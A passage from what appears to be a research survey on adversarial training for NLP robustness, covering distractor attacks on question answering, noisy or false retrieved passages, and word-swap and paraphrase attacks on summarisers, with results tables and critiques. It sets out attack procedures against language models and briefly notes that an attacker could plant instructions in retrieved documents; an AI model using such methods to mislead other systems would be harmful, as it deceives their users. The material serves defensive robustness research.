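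AddSentDiverse still lowered clean F1 by 1.2 points. Wang and Bansal suspected that the model couldn't recognise antonyms, because ordinary word vectors place "domestic" and "foreign" close together. They gave each word in the question and passage two extra inputs indicating whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it. With these features and adversarial training, clean F1 returned to 84.49 and the AddSent score rose to 78.91. Without adversarial training, the features did almost nothing (84.62 clean, 44.60 on AddSent), presumably because overlooking an antonym rarely leads to a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD. This supports the suggestion in the theory section that a model with better features can avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy.

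Most of the remaining errors on AddSent, 88 of 138, were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor. In 46 of the 138, the model took its answer from the distractor. Some of those 46 occurred because the procedure had produced a malformed distractor that actually answered the question.

However, all the attacks in the table rewrite the question by the same basic method, so none is strictly a held-out attack. Wang and Bansal didn't include AddAny, another of Jia and Liang's attacks, which searches for the ten-word sequence that does the most damage to a particular model. The result is usually gibberish full of question words, and it cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Yigit and Amasyali describe a later attack, TASA, that adds a distractor and also substitutes synonyms for the keywords that the true answer sentence shares with the question, so the distractor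 may match the question better than the real answer does. TASA would be a harder test of whether AddSentDiverse teaches models anything beyond matching.

### Newer models and embedding noise

Pretrained transformers were still vulnerable to distractors. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that RoBERTa-base scored an F1 of 45.3 under AddKSentDiverse, another distractor attack. Further training on equal numbers of original and adversarial examples, the latter drawn from several attacks, raised this to 79.4. Clean F1 fell by 2.3 points, twice as much as in Wang and Bansal's experiment, possibly because of the larger adversarial share. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, training helped less against an attack that alters the question, raising F1 only from 36.8 to 45.0, but clean F1 fell by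 only 0.3 points.

Generic adversarial training helps much less against distractors but tends to improve performance on clean data. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, applied two kinds of noise to RoBERTa's word embeddings. The standard method uses two steps of projected gradient descent to find a harmful change for each occurrence of a word, so if "rock" occurs three times, each occurrence gets its own change.

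An alternative, PQAT, stores one change for each distinct word in the passage and another for each distinct word in the question. Repeated words usually mean the same thing, so PQAT shifts every "rock" in the passage in the same direction. It can shift "rock" in the question in a different direction because the question and passage have different roles. Developers discard the stored changes after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

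The next table compares these experiments. The last column is the share of the original gap between clean and attacked F1 that training closed.

| Adversarial training | Base model | Clean F1 | F1 with distractors | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 84.7 → 83.5 | 42.5 → 77.0 | 82% |
| Several text attacks | RoBERTa-base | 81.2 → 78.8 | 45.3 → 79.4 | 95% |
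| Standard embedding noise | RoBERTa-base | 91.5 → 92.1 | 59.7 → 63.2 | 11% |
| PQAT | RoBERTa-base | 91.5 → 92.3 | 59.7 → 64.7 | 16% |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of about 5% from the standard method, but their scores show gains of 3.5 points on AddSent and 3.8 with one random distractor. PQAT adds another 1.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. It also improved exact match on SQuAD 2.0 from 79.8 to 81.7 and accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 74.8% to 76.3%. These gains make PQAT an attractive way to get a slightly better reading-comprehension model.

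The rows are not directly comparable, because the base models differ and the second row uses a different distractor attack. Even the two RoBERTa experiments start from clean scores ten points apart, so their data or settings must also differ. Still, the difference in the last column is too large to attribute easily to the base models or the attack. Training on distractors protects against them much better than embedding noise does, but it lowers clean F1 by a point or two, while embedding noise raises it by about half a point.

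### Varied distractors can still contain a shortcut

In the table, RoBERTa scored slightly higher with distractors than without them after training on several text attacks, which is somewhat suspicious. The explanation may be innocent, such as a different selection of questions. But in a similar case, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found a shortcut.

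They worked with RACE, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. Their version of AddSent alters the question, attaches one of the wrong options and inserts the result at a random place in the passage, then does the same again with a second wrong option. The other three attacks misspell key words, replace the wrong options with phrases taken from the passage, or replace them with options written by a language model. For each kind of adversarial training they altered a quarter of the training examples and added them to the originals, which gives the same 20% adversarial share as in Wang and Bansal's work. A final model trained on all four attacks at once. These are the accuracies of RoBERTa-large in per cent:

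| Adversarial training on | Ordinary RACE | AddSent test | Misspellings test | Extracted options test | Generated options test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| Misspellings | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extracted options | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Generated options | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
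| All four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training on AddSent raised accuracy on AddSent by almost 26 points and lowered it by about 2 points on every other test. Some of the benefit transferred between the two attacks that replace options, and training on extracted options also helped against AddSent. Otherwise, each defence worked mainly against the attack it was trained on.

The AddSent-trained model was right more often on the attacked questions (88.0%) than on the ordinary ones (82.1%). Si and colleagues therefore devised a test in which the inserted text contains the question and the *correct* option. This should make the questions very easy, and the model without adversarial training got 95.8% right. The AddSent-trained model got 19.7% and the one trained on all four attacks got 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

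The likely explanation is that inserted sentences in the training data always contained wrong options. A model can learn to eliminate any option that appears next to text resembling the question, which removes two of the three wrong options on an attacked question. On the diagnostic test, the same rule eliminates the right answer. Random placement doesn't prevent this, because the rule doesn't depend on position.

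The attacks that replace options have a similar flaw. Si and colleagues trained models on the options without the passage or the question. These models chose correctly 73.8% of the time among extracted options and 83.7% among generated ones, compared with 39.8% for the original exam options. The wrong options made by a program evidently look different from the correct ones, which a person wrote.

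AddSentDiverse could share the AddSent problem, because sentences produced by rewriting the question are always false in its training data too. Wang and Bansal's tests include no true sentences of this kind. Their clean score is somewhat reassuring, because the answer sentences in SQuAD often resemble the question and the model still used them. To settle the matter, researchers could add true restatements of the question to some training paragraphs, so that resembling the question no longer counts for or against a sentence, and then repeat Si and colleagues' diagnostic.

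### Missing data or a weak model?

If a model fails on distractors, its training data may have lacked such cases, or the model may be unable to handle them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheap way to tell the difference. Take a finished model, fine-tune it on a small number of the difficult examples, and test it again on both kinds of data. There are three outcomes:

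- The model recovers on the difficult examples and keeps its clean score. Its original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes much. The model itself probably has a weakness.
- The clean score falls. The difficult examples conflict with the ordinary data in some way, perhaps because they contain a shortcut of their own.

Liu and colleagues first tried this on sentence pairs, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Adding "and true is true" to a sentence badly hurt the models' accuracy, but one model closed over 90% of the gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The problem was missing training data. Fine-tuning on misspelt words hardly helped, even for a model that took individual letters as input. A third set, on numerical reasoning, produced the third outcome, in which the models closed the whole gap but lost clean accuracy. They found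 that three simple rules could solve over 80% of the examples in this set. For instance, 95% of the sentences containing "more than" or "less than" had the same label.

Jia and Liang's distractors also produced the third outcome. After fine-tuning on 400 adversarial examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost about 7% on ordinary SQuAD. A second network, QANet, behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues suspected the position shortcut, since the distractors always came at the end of the passage. The model may also have partly forgotten the ordinary task, because they fine-tuned it only on adversarial examples. Wang and Bansal's training data was 80% ordinary, and their model lost much less on ordinary SQuAD.

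Wang and Bansal's results suggest that most of the distractor problem was missing data, since better examples repaired most of it without any change to the model. The remaining loss of accuracy on clean data looks more like a weakness of the model, because adding antonym features removed it. Si and colleagues' diagnostic complicates the first conclusion, because a model can also appear to recover by learning a new shortcut. Fine-tuning on difficult examples can separate a data problem from a model problem only if those examples contain no giveaways. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) takes up this concern and tries to adapt the fine-tuning method to question answering, on the grounds that follow-up work had mostly concentrated on sentence pairs.

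Models may also lack robustness because SQuAD marks a single answer for each question, so they never have to deal with two plausible candidates. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) describes a training method that adds artificial extra answers, and reports that it made models markedly more robust to adversarial attacks. Without the extra answers, the benefit disappeared, and the performance gap under attack was 41.3, compared with 40.7 for default training. The result is useful because the training data doesn't imitate the attack, so it contains no imitation with a giveaway that a model could learn.

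### Questions that lose their answer

A distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite case, where the question changes so that the old answer no longer applies. They use "undersensitivity" for the form of overstability in which a model gives the old answer anyway. Given a text about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, BERT-large correctly answered that the fort was renamed San Mateo, with 98% probability. When the question became "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

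Their attack replaces a name with another of the same kind, or a word with another of the same part of speech, and can repeat this several times. It succeeds only if the model gives its old answer with a higher probability than before. They tested BERT-large after training it on SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 43,000 questions that people wrote to have no answer in the passage. A single change, chosen from at most 32 candidates, succeeded on more than 60% of questions when the attack replaced ordinary words and on 34% when it replaced names. With more searching, these rates rose to 95% for ordinary words and over 50% for names. When the model was trained on the original SQuAD instead, a single name change succeeded on 70% of questions, so the unanswerable questions helped but left a large weakness.

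Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful examples of each kind of attack and judged 84% of the name changes valid, but only 51% of the word changes. The rest had grammatical errors, made no sense or still had the same answer. About 5% of the name changes and 15% of the word changes had kept their answer, so a developer who labels every altered question "no answer" will sometimes teach the model to reject a correct answer.

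Welbl and colleagues tested two defences, adding altered questions to the training data and adversarial training. Both made the attack much less effective, even when it used substitutions held out from training, and neither lowered scores on clean data. The defended models also did better on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. When the training data had a bias that the test data lacked, the defended models beat a conventional model by up to 10.9 F1 points.

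The improvement on distractors matters more because distractors are a different kind of attack. A plausible reason for it is that both tasks require the model to check that the names in the question match those in the passage. Unlike AddSent training, the altered questions also leave no inserted sentence in the passage for the model to recognise. As in Chen and colleagues' work on synonyms and antonyms, teaching a model when its output *should* change can reduce overstability with little loss of performance on clean data.

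### Synonym substitution and the adversarial share

Li's retraining experiment is about oversensitivity. Its attack, QA-Attack, scores each word by how much attention the model gives it and how much removing it changes the answer. It then replaces the five highest-scoring words with synonyms that BERT suggests. Li added the altered examples to the SQuAD 1.1 training data for T5, a general text-to-text model from Google, and did the same with examples from four other attacks.

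Clean F1 rose slightly when adversarial examples made up less than 30% of the training data, and fell above that. F1 under attack kept rising up to 40%, the highest share tested in that part of the experiment. The best share therefore depends on how much clean performance a developer is willing to give up. Li treats the 30% threshold as something to find by trial for each case, which seems right, since clean F1 fell by over a point at 20% in Wang and Bansal's experiment and by less than a point at about 50% in Jia and Liang's.

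The evidence for the 30% threshold is weak, though the general pattern is still plausible. Li presents the result in charts without printed values and doesn't make clear whether each retrained model faced the attack it had trained on or a different one. The attacked models in the retraining chart score between 55 and 70 F1 even without adversarial training, whereas elsewhere in the thesis QA-Attack reduces T5's exact match on the same dataset to about 5%, so the two experiments can't have used the same test. The thesis also lists some F1 scores that are lower than the corresponding exact match, such as 6.4 and 13.3 for BERT, which is impossible under the usual definitions because every exact match has an F1 of 1.

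Word replacement can also make the labels wrong, because BERT suggests words that fit the gap but may change the meaning. For example, "lost" fits as well as "gained" in "The company gained customers". If such a replacement isn't filtered out, training on the old answer teaches the model overstability.

### Irrelevant and false passages

All these experiments supply a passage that contains the answer, or at least was written to go with the question. A system that retrieves its own passages may instead get one that is irrelevant or wrong. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Without any passage, Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, correctly named the actor who played Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. Given a passage about an actor *named* Jason, who had played a character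 called Cooper, it answered incorrectly. This is the same distractor problem, but here a search engine supplied the distractor by accident.

For Yoran and colleagues, a relevant passage should improve a robust model's answers, and an irrelevant one should not make them worse. Llama-2-13B failed both requirements on some question sets. Even the top result from a Google search of Wikipedia lowered its accuracy on two of the five sets, and a random passage lowered it sharply on all five.

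Fine-tuning used about 1,000 simple questions, or about 500 that take several steps to answer, and took no more than a few hours. For each search, the training example contained, with equal probability, the top result, a low-ranked result (usually about the tenth) or a passage fetched for a different question. The correct answer stayed the same in all three cases.

When given the top search result, the fine-tuned model beat both the prompted model and a model fine-tuned without passages on all three question sets with training data. When given random passages, it did about as well as the model fine-tuned without them, so the irrelevant text no longer did much harm. No overall loss appeared when the passage was relevant, but with 500 test questions per set, a score near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

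An alternative that needs no training had a clearer drawback. A separate, smaller model checked whether the passage supported the answer, and if it did not, the system answered without the passage. This prevented nearly all the harm from bad passages but also discarded many good ones.

Unlike AddSent, training with irrelevant passages can reward guessing. This happens when the answer is neither in the passage nor among the facts the model has already learned. Yoran and colleagues tried to limit this by removing simple questions that GPT-3, a much larger model, answered incorrectly. However, Llama-2-13B probably hasn't learned every fact that GPT-3 has, and they acknowledge that some examples may still have had this problem. For such questions, "I don't know" would often be a better target for a deployed system.

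Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, compared irrelevant passages, relevant but unhelpful passages, and "counterfactual" passages, which state something false. The counterfactual passages did the most damage and the irrelevant ones did very little. This seems to contradict Yoran and colleagues' result with random passages. A likely reason for the difference is that Fang and colleagues' models also received a correct passage, and so had something better to rely on than memory.

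Their method, RAAT, brings back the min-max idea. For each question, the model processes one correct context and three noisy ones. Training uses the noisy context with the highest loss, plus a penalty. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) sets out the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

Here $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest losses, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the losses are 0.5 for the irrelevant passage, 0.9 for the unhelpful one and 1.6 for the false one, and that $w$ is 0.1. The total loss is $1.6 + 0.1 \times 1.1^2 \approx 1.72$. Most of it comes from the false passage, so this update mainly teaches the model to resist false passages. On another question, the unhelpful passage might have the highest loss.

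The penalty is meant to keep the losses close together so that the model does not overreact to the hardest case. As written, however, it also falls when the model does worse on the easiest passage. In the example, raising the lowest loss by a small amount reduces the total by 0.22 times that amount. A large $w$ could therefore harm performance on easy inputs.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with RAAT and tested it in four conditions, three with noise and one without. It scored between 85.1 and 87.2 F1 in all of them. RAAT beat ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of all the noise types in every condition, by an average of 2.1 points, so it does not seem to harm performance when the passages are good.

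Developers may find the comparison with simpler training more useful. Fine-tuning on the full mixture of noise was already significantly better than fine-tuning on correct passages alone. It was also better than Yoran and colleagues' method, which is understandable because their mixture contained irrelevant passages but no deliberately false ones. As with Wang and Bansal's distractors, much of the benefit came from the variety of the examples, and the more elaborate min-max procedure added a couple of points.

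Even those two points may not carry over to stronger models. Relevant but unhelpful passages reduced Llama-2-7B's F1 by 12.5% but Llama-2-13B's by only 7%. In 2020, Si and colleagues similarly found that the models with the best clean scores generally lost the least under attack. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training in the Era of Powerful LLMs* mainly argues that such training helps less as models get stronger. The Llama 2 models date from 2023 and are small by present standards, so Yoran's and Fang's figures are better evidence of which training mixtures work than of how much a current system would gain.

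However, a stronger model won't remove the difficulty with false passages. A passage that contradicts what the model learned in training may be wrong, or it may report something that has changed since then, such as a new head of government. Training only on false passages teaches the model to answer from memory, which is a mistake when the passage is more recent. The training data would need both kinds of contradiction and some evidence for telling them apart, such as dates, sources or agreement between several passages. An attacker can fake some of that evidence, or plant instructions in the document instead of false facts.

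## Controlled experiments in summarisation: reworded sources, false facts and bias

In question answering, adding a distractor sentence leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, but most attacks on summarisers reword the source. The defender then trains the model to write the same summary for the reworded source, which is only right if the rewording kept the meaning. In several published examples it didn't. Some researchers instead keep the source unchanged and train the model against false statements in the summary. This avoids the problem with rewording but has its own weaknesses.

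### AdvSeq: gradient noise and word swaps

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Precisely the Point*, tested how easily small changes to a source mislead BART, a model in which an encoder reads the document and a decoder writes the summary. They used 2,000 articles from XSum, the BBC collection in which Maynez and colleagues had found so many unsupported summaries. The attack works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the article in turn and measure how much less likely the reference summary becomes. Start with the words that matter most.
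2. Replace the word with one of its ten nearest neighbours among the word embeddings.
3. Keep the replacement if it lowers the summary's BLEU score.
4. Stop once the altered article is an edit distance of 30 from the original.

BART's scores fell from 35.96 to 32.83 on ROUGE-L, from 16.74 to 14.18 on FactCC and from 43.46 to 41.20 on QuestEval. These falls suggest that BART had started to generate claims the altered article didn't support. FactCC and QuestEval are better evidence of this than ROUGE-L because they compare the summary with the altered article.

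The defence, AdvSeq, trains on two kinds of altered article. AdvGrad adds noise to the word embeddings of the source and of the reference summary, using one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. AdvSwap changes actual words. It picks the 15% of words with the largest gradients, which are roughly those that matter most to the summary, and replaces each word $x_t$ with

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{x_i \neq x_t}\; \cos\left(e_{x_i} - e_{x_t},\; g\right)$$

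Here $e$ is a word's embedding and $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The cosine is close to 1 when the step from the old word to the new one points in that direction. The search covers only nearby words, in the hope that they mean something similar.

Conventional adversarial training would pair the altered article with the reference summary. AdvSeq uses a consistency loss instead, which compares the model's predictions for the altered article with its predictions for the original. For each word of the summary, let $p$ be the predicted probabilities given the original and $q$ those given the altered version. The loss adds up the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

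$$KL_S(p,q) = \sum_w \big(p(w) - q(w)\big)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose the model gives "plane" 80% and "planes" 20% on the original article, but gives each 50% on the altered one. The loss is $0.3 \ln 1.6 + 0.3 \ln 2.5 \approx 0.42$, and it would be zero if the two predictions matched. The model also trains on the original articles with their reference summaries, so it can't satisfy the consistency loss by ignoring its input.

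The table compares AdvSeq with two existing methods, FreeLB and R3F, on XSum and on CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences. FreeLB trains on gradient noise without a consistency loss, and R3F combines random noise with a consistency loss similar to AdvSeq's. All scores are for unaltered test articles.

| Training | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum QuestEval | XSum FactCC | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM QuestEval | CNN/DM FactCC |
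|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 36.88 | 45.89 | 23.64 | 40.79 | 51.15 | 76.09 |
| FreeLB | 36.89 | 45.90 | 23.13 | 40.83 | 51.18 | 76.53 |
| R3F | 37.24 | 45.83 | 26.10 | 41.00 | 51.14 | 76.64 |
| AdvGrad only | 37.81 | 47.82 | 23.49 | 41.36 | 50.67 | 75.06 |
| AdvSwap only | 37.21 | 47.25 | 24.70 | 41.35 | 51.21 | 74.46 |
| AdvSeq (both) | 37.69 | 47.61 | 24.67 | 41.79 | 51.50 | 72.43 |

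FreeLB barely improved BART, while AdvGrad raised its ROUGE-L by nearly a point on XSum. Both methods add generic noise, but AdvGrad also uses a consistency loss, which accounts for the difference. When Wu and colleagues removed that loss, all five of AdvGrad's XSum scores became identical to FreeLB's. AdvSwap is more targeted than AdvGrad because it changes the words on which the summary depends. With the same loss, it gained less than AdvGrad in ROUGE and QuestEval on XSum but more in FactCC.

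AdvSeq's measured effect on the faithfulness of summaries depends on the metric. QuestEval scores rose on both datasets, but the FactCC score fell by 3.7 points on CNN/Daily Mail. Wu and colleagues prefer QuestEval because an earlier study found that it agrees better with human judgement. However, largely the same team relied on FactCC in another 2022 paper, *FRSUM*, and cited a human evaluation to support it. *Precisely the Point* cites the same evaluation as a reason to distrust such scores.

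Human ratings slightly favour AdvSeq. Two annotators compared its summaries of 100 XSum articles with those of ordinary BART. They judged AdvSeq's summary more faithful in 27.0% of comparisons, less faithful in 19.5% and equally faithful in the rest. They found it more informative in 33.5% and less informative in 23.0%. With only 100 articles, either difference could be due to chance. AdvSeq needs about four times as much computing time per batch as ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.7 times as much memory.

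### SummAttacker and dual augmentation

A different Chen from the one behind *Balanced Adversarial Training* led a similar project. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, built an attack called SummAttacker, which needs fewer trial summaries because it chooses each word by attention:

1. Find the word that received the highest attention score at any point while the model was writing. Skip it if it is a person's name or a place.
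2. Have BART propose ten words that would fit in its place, and filter out antonyms and very common function words.
3. Choose the candidate that lies most nearly in the harmful direction, by the same cosine rule as in AdvSwap.

The attack changes one word per document on Gigaword, where documents average 70 words, and 5% of the words on CNN/Daily Mail, or about 35 in a typical article.

Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that the attack had made worse and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. Word association seems to explain some errors. In an article about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies, the attack replaced "government" with "party". BART then wrote that Obama wanted voters to back the policies of the "gop", the opposing Republican Party. In the data, "party" occurs alongside "gop" six times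 as often as "government" does.

The defence, DASum, adds four losses together:

- the ordinary loss on the original document;
- the same loss on a document altered by SummAttacker, with the original summary as the target;
- the loss when the decoder works from blurred versions of the preceding words;
- a consistency loss, like AdvSeq's, which keeps the predictions from the altered versions close to those from the original.

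The blurring is the second half of the "dual augmentation". In place of each summary word, DASum computes an average of the embeddings of all the words that the model considers likely. If the model gives "attorney" 60% and "lawyer" 40%, the average lies two-fifths of the way from "attorney" to "lawyer". DASum then mixes the resulting internal state $\hat{h}$ with the ordinary one $h$ at a randomly chosen layer of the decoder:

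$$\tilde{h} = 0.7\,h + 0.3\,\hat{h}$$

The training is meant to prepare the decoder for its own mistakes, because one wrong word affects every later word. Chen and colleagues found that the internal states for an original document and its attacked version move further apart as they pass through BART's decoder.

These are the scores under attack. SSTIA is an earlier method that blurs the decoder's input but doesn't train on altered documents.

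| Training | Gigaword ROUGE-1 | Gigaword QuestEval | CNN/DM ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 | 19.76 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 23.76 | 37.49 | 20.21 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 | 27.14 |
| DASum without altered documents | 36.71 | 25.76 | – | – |
| DASum without blurring | 37.36 | 25.79 | – | – |
| DASum without consistency loss | 37.21 | 25.87 | – | – |

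Removing the altered documents lowered DASum's ROUGE-1 score on Gigaword by 1.44 points, about half of its lead over BART. These targeted examples were therefore the most useful single part, although the other parts together contributed about as much.

Chen and colleagues present most of the clean scores in charts, which they say show DASum ahead there too. The text gives a few of the changes under attack. On Gigaword, the attack lowered SSTIA's ROUGE-1 by 4.01, from a clean score of about 40.6, and DASum's ROUGE-2 by 2.22, from about 20.8. For CNN/Daily Mail, the AdvSeq paper reported a clean ROUGE-1 of 44.08 for ordinary BART. If BART did equally well in Chen's experiment, the attack lowered its score by between seven and eight points, and DASum's score under attack was within two points of BART's clean score.

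Another test replaced words in Gigaword with common misspellings, so that one article listed a "lick of illumination" among the causes of a stampede. DASum's scores, again shown in charts, fell the least. But its training data included natural spelling errors and SummAttacker's substitutions, so neither test used a held-out attack.

### FRSUM: wrong names and numbers from the source

Summarisers often mix up facts from the source, for instance by giving one person's age as another's. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) targeted this error by altering the competition between possible next words, leaving the source unchanged.

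The test checks whether a model assigns more probability to any wrong name or number from the article than to the right one. If the reference summary reads "The vaccine was approved in 2019" and the article also mentions 2014, the model is given the article and the summary as far as "approved in", and it fails if it gives 2014 a higher probability than 2019. BART failed on 26.7% of the names and numbers in XSum and 29.0% in CNN/Daily Mail, and T5 failed on more than 37% in both. Across five systems, those with higher failure rates also tended to write more summaries that people judged incorrect (correlation 0.57).

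In training, FRSUM adds a penalty when the right name or number $s$ doesn't beat the strongest wrong one $s^a$ by a margin $\gamma$:

$$d = \max\big(\ln p(s^a) - \ln p(s) + \gamma,\; 0\big)$$

If the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.4 and 2019 a probability of 0.3, then with a margin of 0.5 the penalty is $0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79$. When the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, the penalty is zero. For longer names, FRSUM applies the penalty to each word part in turn.

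FRSUM also adds noise to the encoder's output before it computes the penalty. It calculates this noise with the usual gradient step, but maximises the loss on that one name or number rather than on the whole summary.

| Model and data | Failures on the test (%) | FactCC | SummaC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 26.7 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 25.5 | 25.7 → 25.8 | 36.9 → 36.8 |
| BART, CNN/DM | 29.0 → 27.5 | 80.7 → 83.2 | 78.7 → 80.4 | 40.6 → 40.2 |
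| T5, XSum | 37.3 → 35.7 | 23.9 → 24.9 | 23.0 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 33.5 |
| T5, CNN/DM | 37.5 → 36.4 | 75.3 → 76.4 | 74.8 → 74.8 | 40.2 → 39.7 |

SummaC is another faithfulness score, based on entailment. The gains and the drop in ROUGE are both modest. Oddly, the failure rate fell by less than a tenth in every row, even though the training directly targets it.

Human annotators, who counted errors in 100 T5 summaries from each dataset, found a larger improvement. On CNN/Daily Mail, the errors that FRSUM targets (mainly wrong names and numbers) fell from 27.5 to 14.0. On XSum they fell from 51.5 to roughly 42, although the paper's figures for this don't quite agree. The halving on CNN/Daily Mail is hard to reconcile with a failure rate that fell by only about 3%. One possible explanation is that many of the failures never reach the finished summary, because the model writes a different sentence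 there. With samples of this size, the true reduction in errors could also be much smaller than half.

CLIFF, an older method that trains on artificially corrupted summaries, reduced the same errors to 18.0 on CNN/Daily Mail. The annotators also ranked the systems' summaries on that dataset by how informative they were, placing FRSUM's first 42.5% of the time, T5's 40.0% and CLIFF's 26.0%. FRSUM's advantage over CLIFF may therefore lie more in how informative its summaries remain.

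FRSUM has no direct way to discourage names that the article doesn't contain, because its wrong candidates all come from the article. These errors rose from 35.0 to 35.5 on XSum and from 0.5 to 2.0 on CNN/Daily Mail. Wu and colleagues blame the XSum references, which contain many such names. When a reference contains one, the penalty may even do harm, because it rewards the model for preferring the unsupported name to every supported one.

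### AdvSumm: generic noise against biased summaries

Summarisers can also make errors that follow stereotypes. In an example from *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), BART's summaries described a footballer as Indian when the article named him Ram Gupta and as Vietnamese when it named him Minh Nguyen. The team tested for such errors using articles in which researchers had changed people's names but not their other biographical details, and counted how often the summary gave a different nationality from the article.

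Although the aim is specific, the training is generic. AdvSumm applies the fast gradient sign method to the encoder's output $e$, with strength $\varepsilon$ and loss $L$, and trains the model to produce the reference summary anyway:

$$e' = e + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

The training data contains no swapped names or politically slanted rewrites, so the experiment tests whether training on generic noise can fix a specific failure.

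| Model | Wrong nationality (%) | ROUGE-1 on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61 | 43.45 |
| BART with paraphrased training data | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.76 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.72 | 37.86 |

For BART, AdvSumm removed more than two-thirds of the wrong nationalities. The largest fall was for Asian nationalities, from 13.41% to 4.42%. AdvSumm also lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score by 3.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it doesn't compromise quality. Flan-T5, which had already learned to follow instructions on many tasks, rarely made the mistake even without AdvSumm. AdvSumm lowered its score by two points with almost no benefit.

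A model can also lower its wrong-nationality rate by leaving nationality out of its summaries. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the summaries gave the correct nationality, so it's unclear whether the model learned to read it from the article or just became less likely to mention it.

The measure of political slant has a similar flaw, because it also falls when a summary is shorter or vaguer. Gupta and colleagues had the models write neutral summaries from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist reports of the same event, then added up the words' "arousal" ratings, which measure how stirring they are. AdvSumm cut BART's total from 2.09 to 0.92, again with a loss of about three ROUGE points. When they raised the noise for Flan-T5 to ten times the chosen strength, the total reached its lowest value, 0.45, but ROUGE-1 fell from 44.81 to 14.52, so the summaries were probably of very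 little use.

AdvGrad uses similar noise, yet it raised ROUGE on XSum. One likely reason is that AdvSeq also trains on clean articles, while each AdvSumm update uses only the noisy version. The strength and position of the noise also differ, so the drop in performance on clean articles may be due more to how the developers tuned the method than to gradient noise itself.

### Retraining on paraphrased sentences

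Li's paraphrase attack ranks sentences by influence, deleting each one in turn and measuring the change in the summary's ROUGE score. It then rewrites the top 20%, up to five sentences. Sentences are a natural unit to change because abstractive summarisers draw on several words at once, so replacing one word with a synonym may make no difference.

Li added these paraphrased articles to the XSum training data of Pegasus, Google's summariser, and did the same with articles from four word-level or sentence-level attacks. The ROUGE score on clean articles rose moderately when the share of adversarial articles was below 30% and fell at higher shares. The score under attack kept rising up to 40%, the highest share tested for robustness. Li found the paraphrases more useful than the other attacks' examples, especially at higher shares.

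The pattern and threshold are the same as in Li's question-answering experiment, and the evidence has the same weaknesses. The values appear only in charts. The clean chart's scale runs from 15 to 35, but Pegasus scores 47.6 in ROUGE-1 on XSum elsewhere in the thesis, so the chart probably uses a different score or different articles. There are also no human ratings of the retrained model's summaries. A rise in ROUGE could mean that the model became more faithful, or only that it learned to keep the reference's phrasing when the source's wording changes.

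### When the altered source means something else

All the methods that alter the source assume that the old summary is still right. The published examples don't always bear this out.

| Method | Change to the source | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SummAttacker | "spokesman" → "spokesperson" | Practically none |
| SummAttacker | "government" → "party" | Obama asks for support for his party's policies |
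| SummAttacker | "wildfire" → "bonfire" | A different kind of fire |
| Word-swap attack on BART | "aeroplane" → "aeroplanes" | More than one aircraft |
| AdvSwap training example | "struck by a girl" → "strike girls" | Garbled, and the boy may now be the attacker |
| Li's paraphrase | Leaves out a lake's 15 million years of isolation | The source no longer states a fact |

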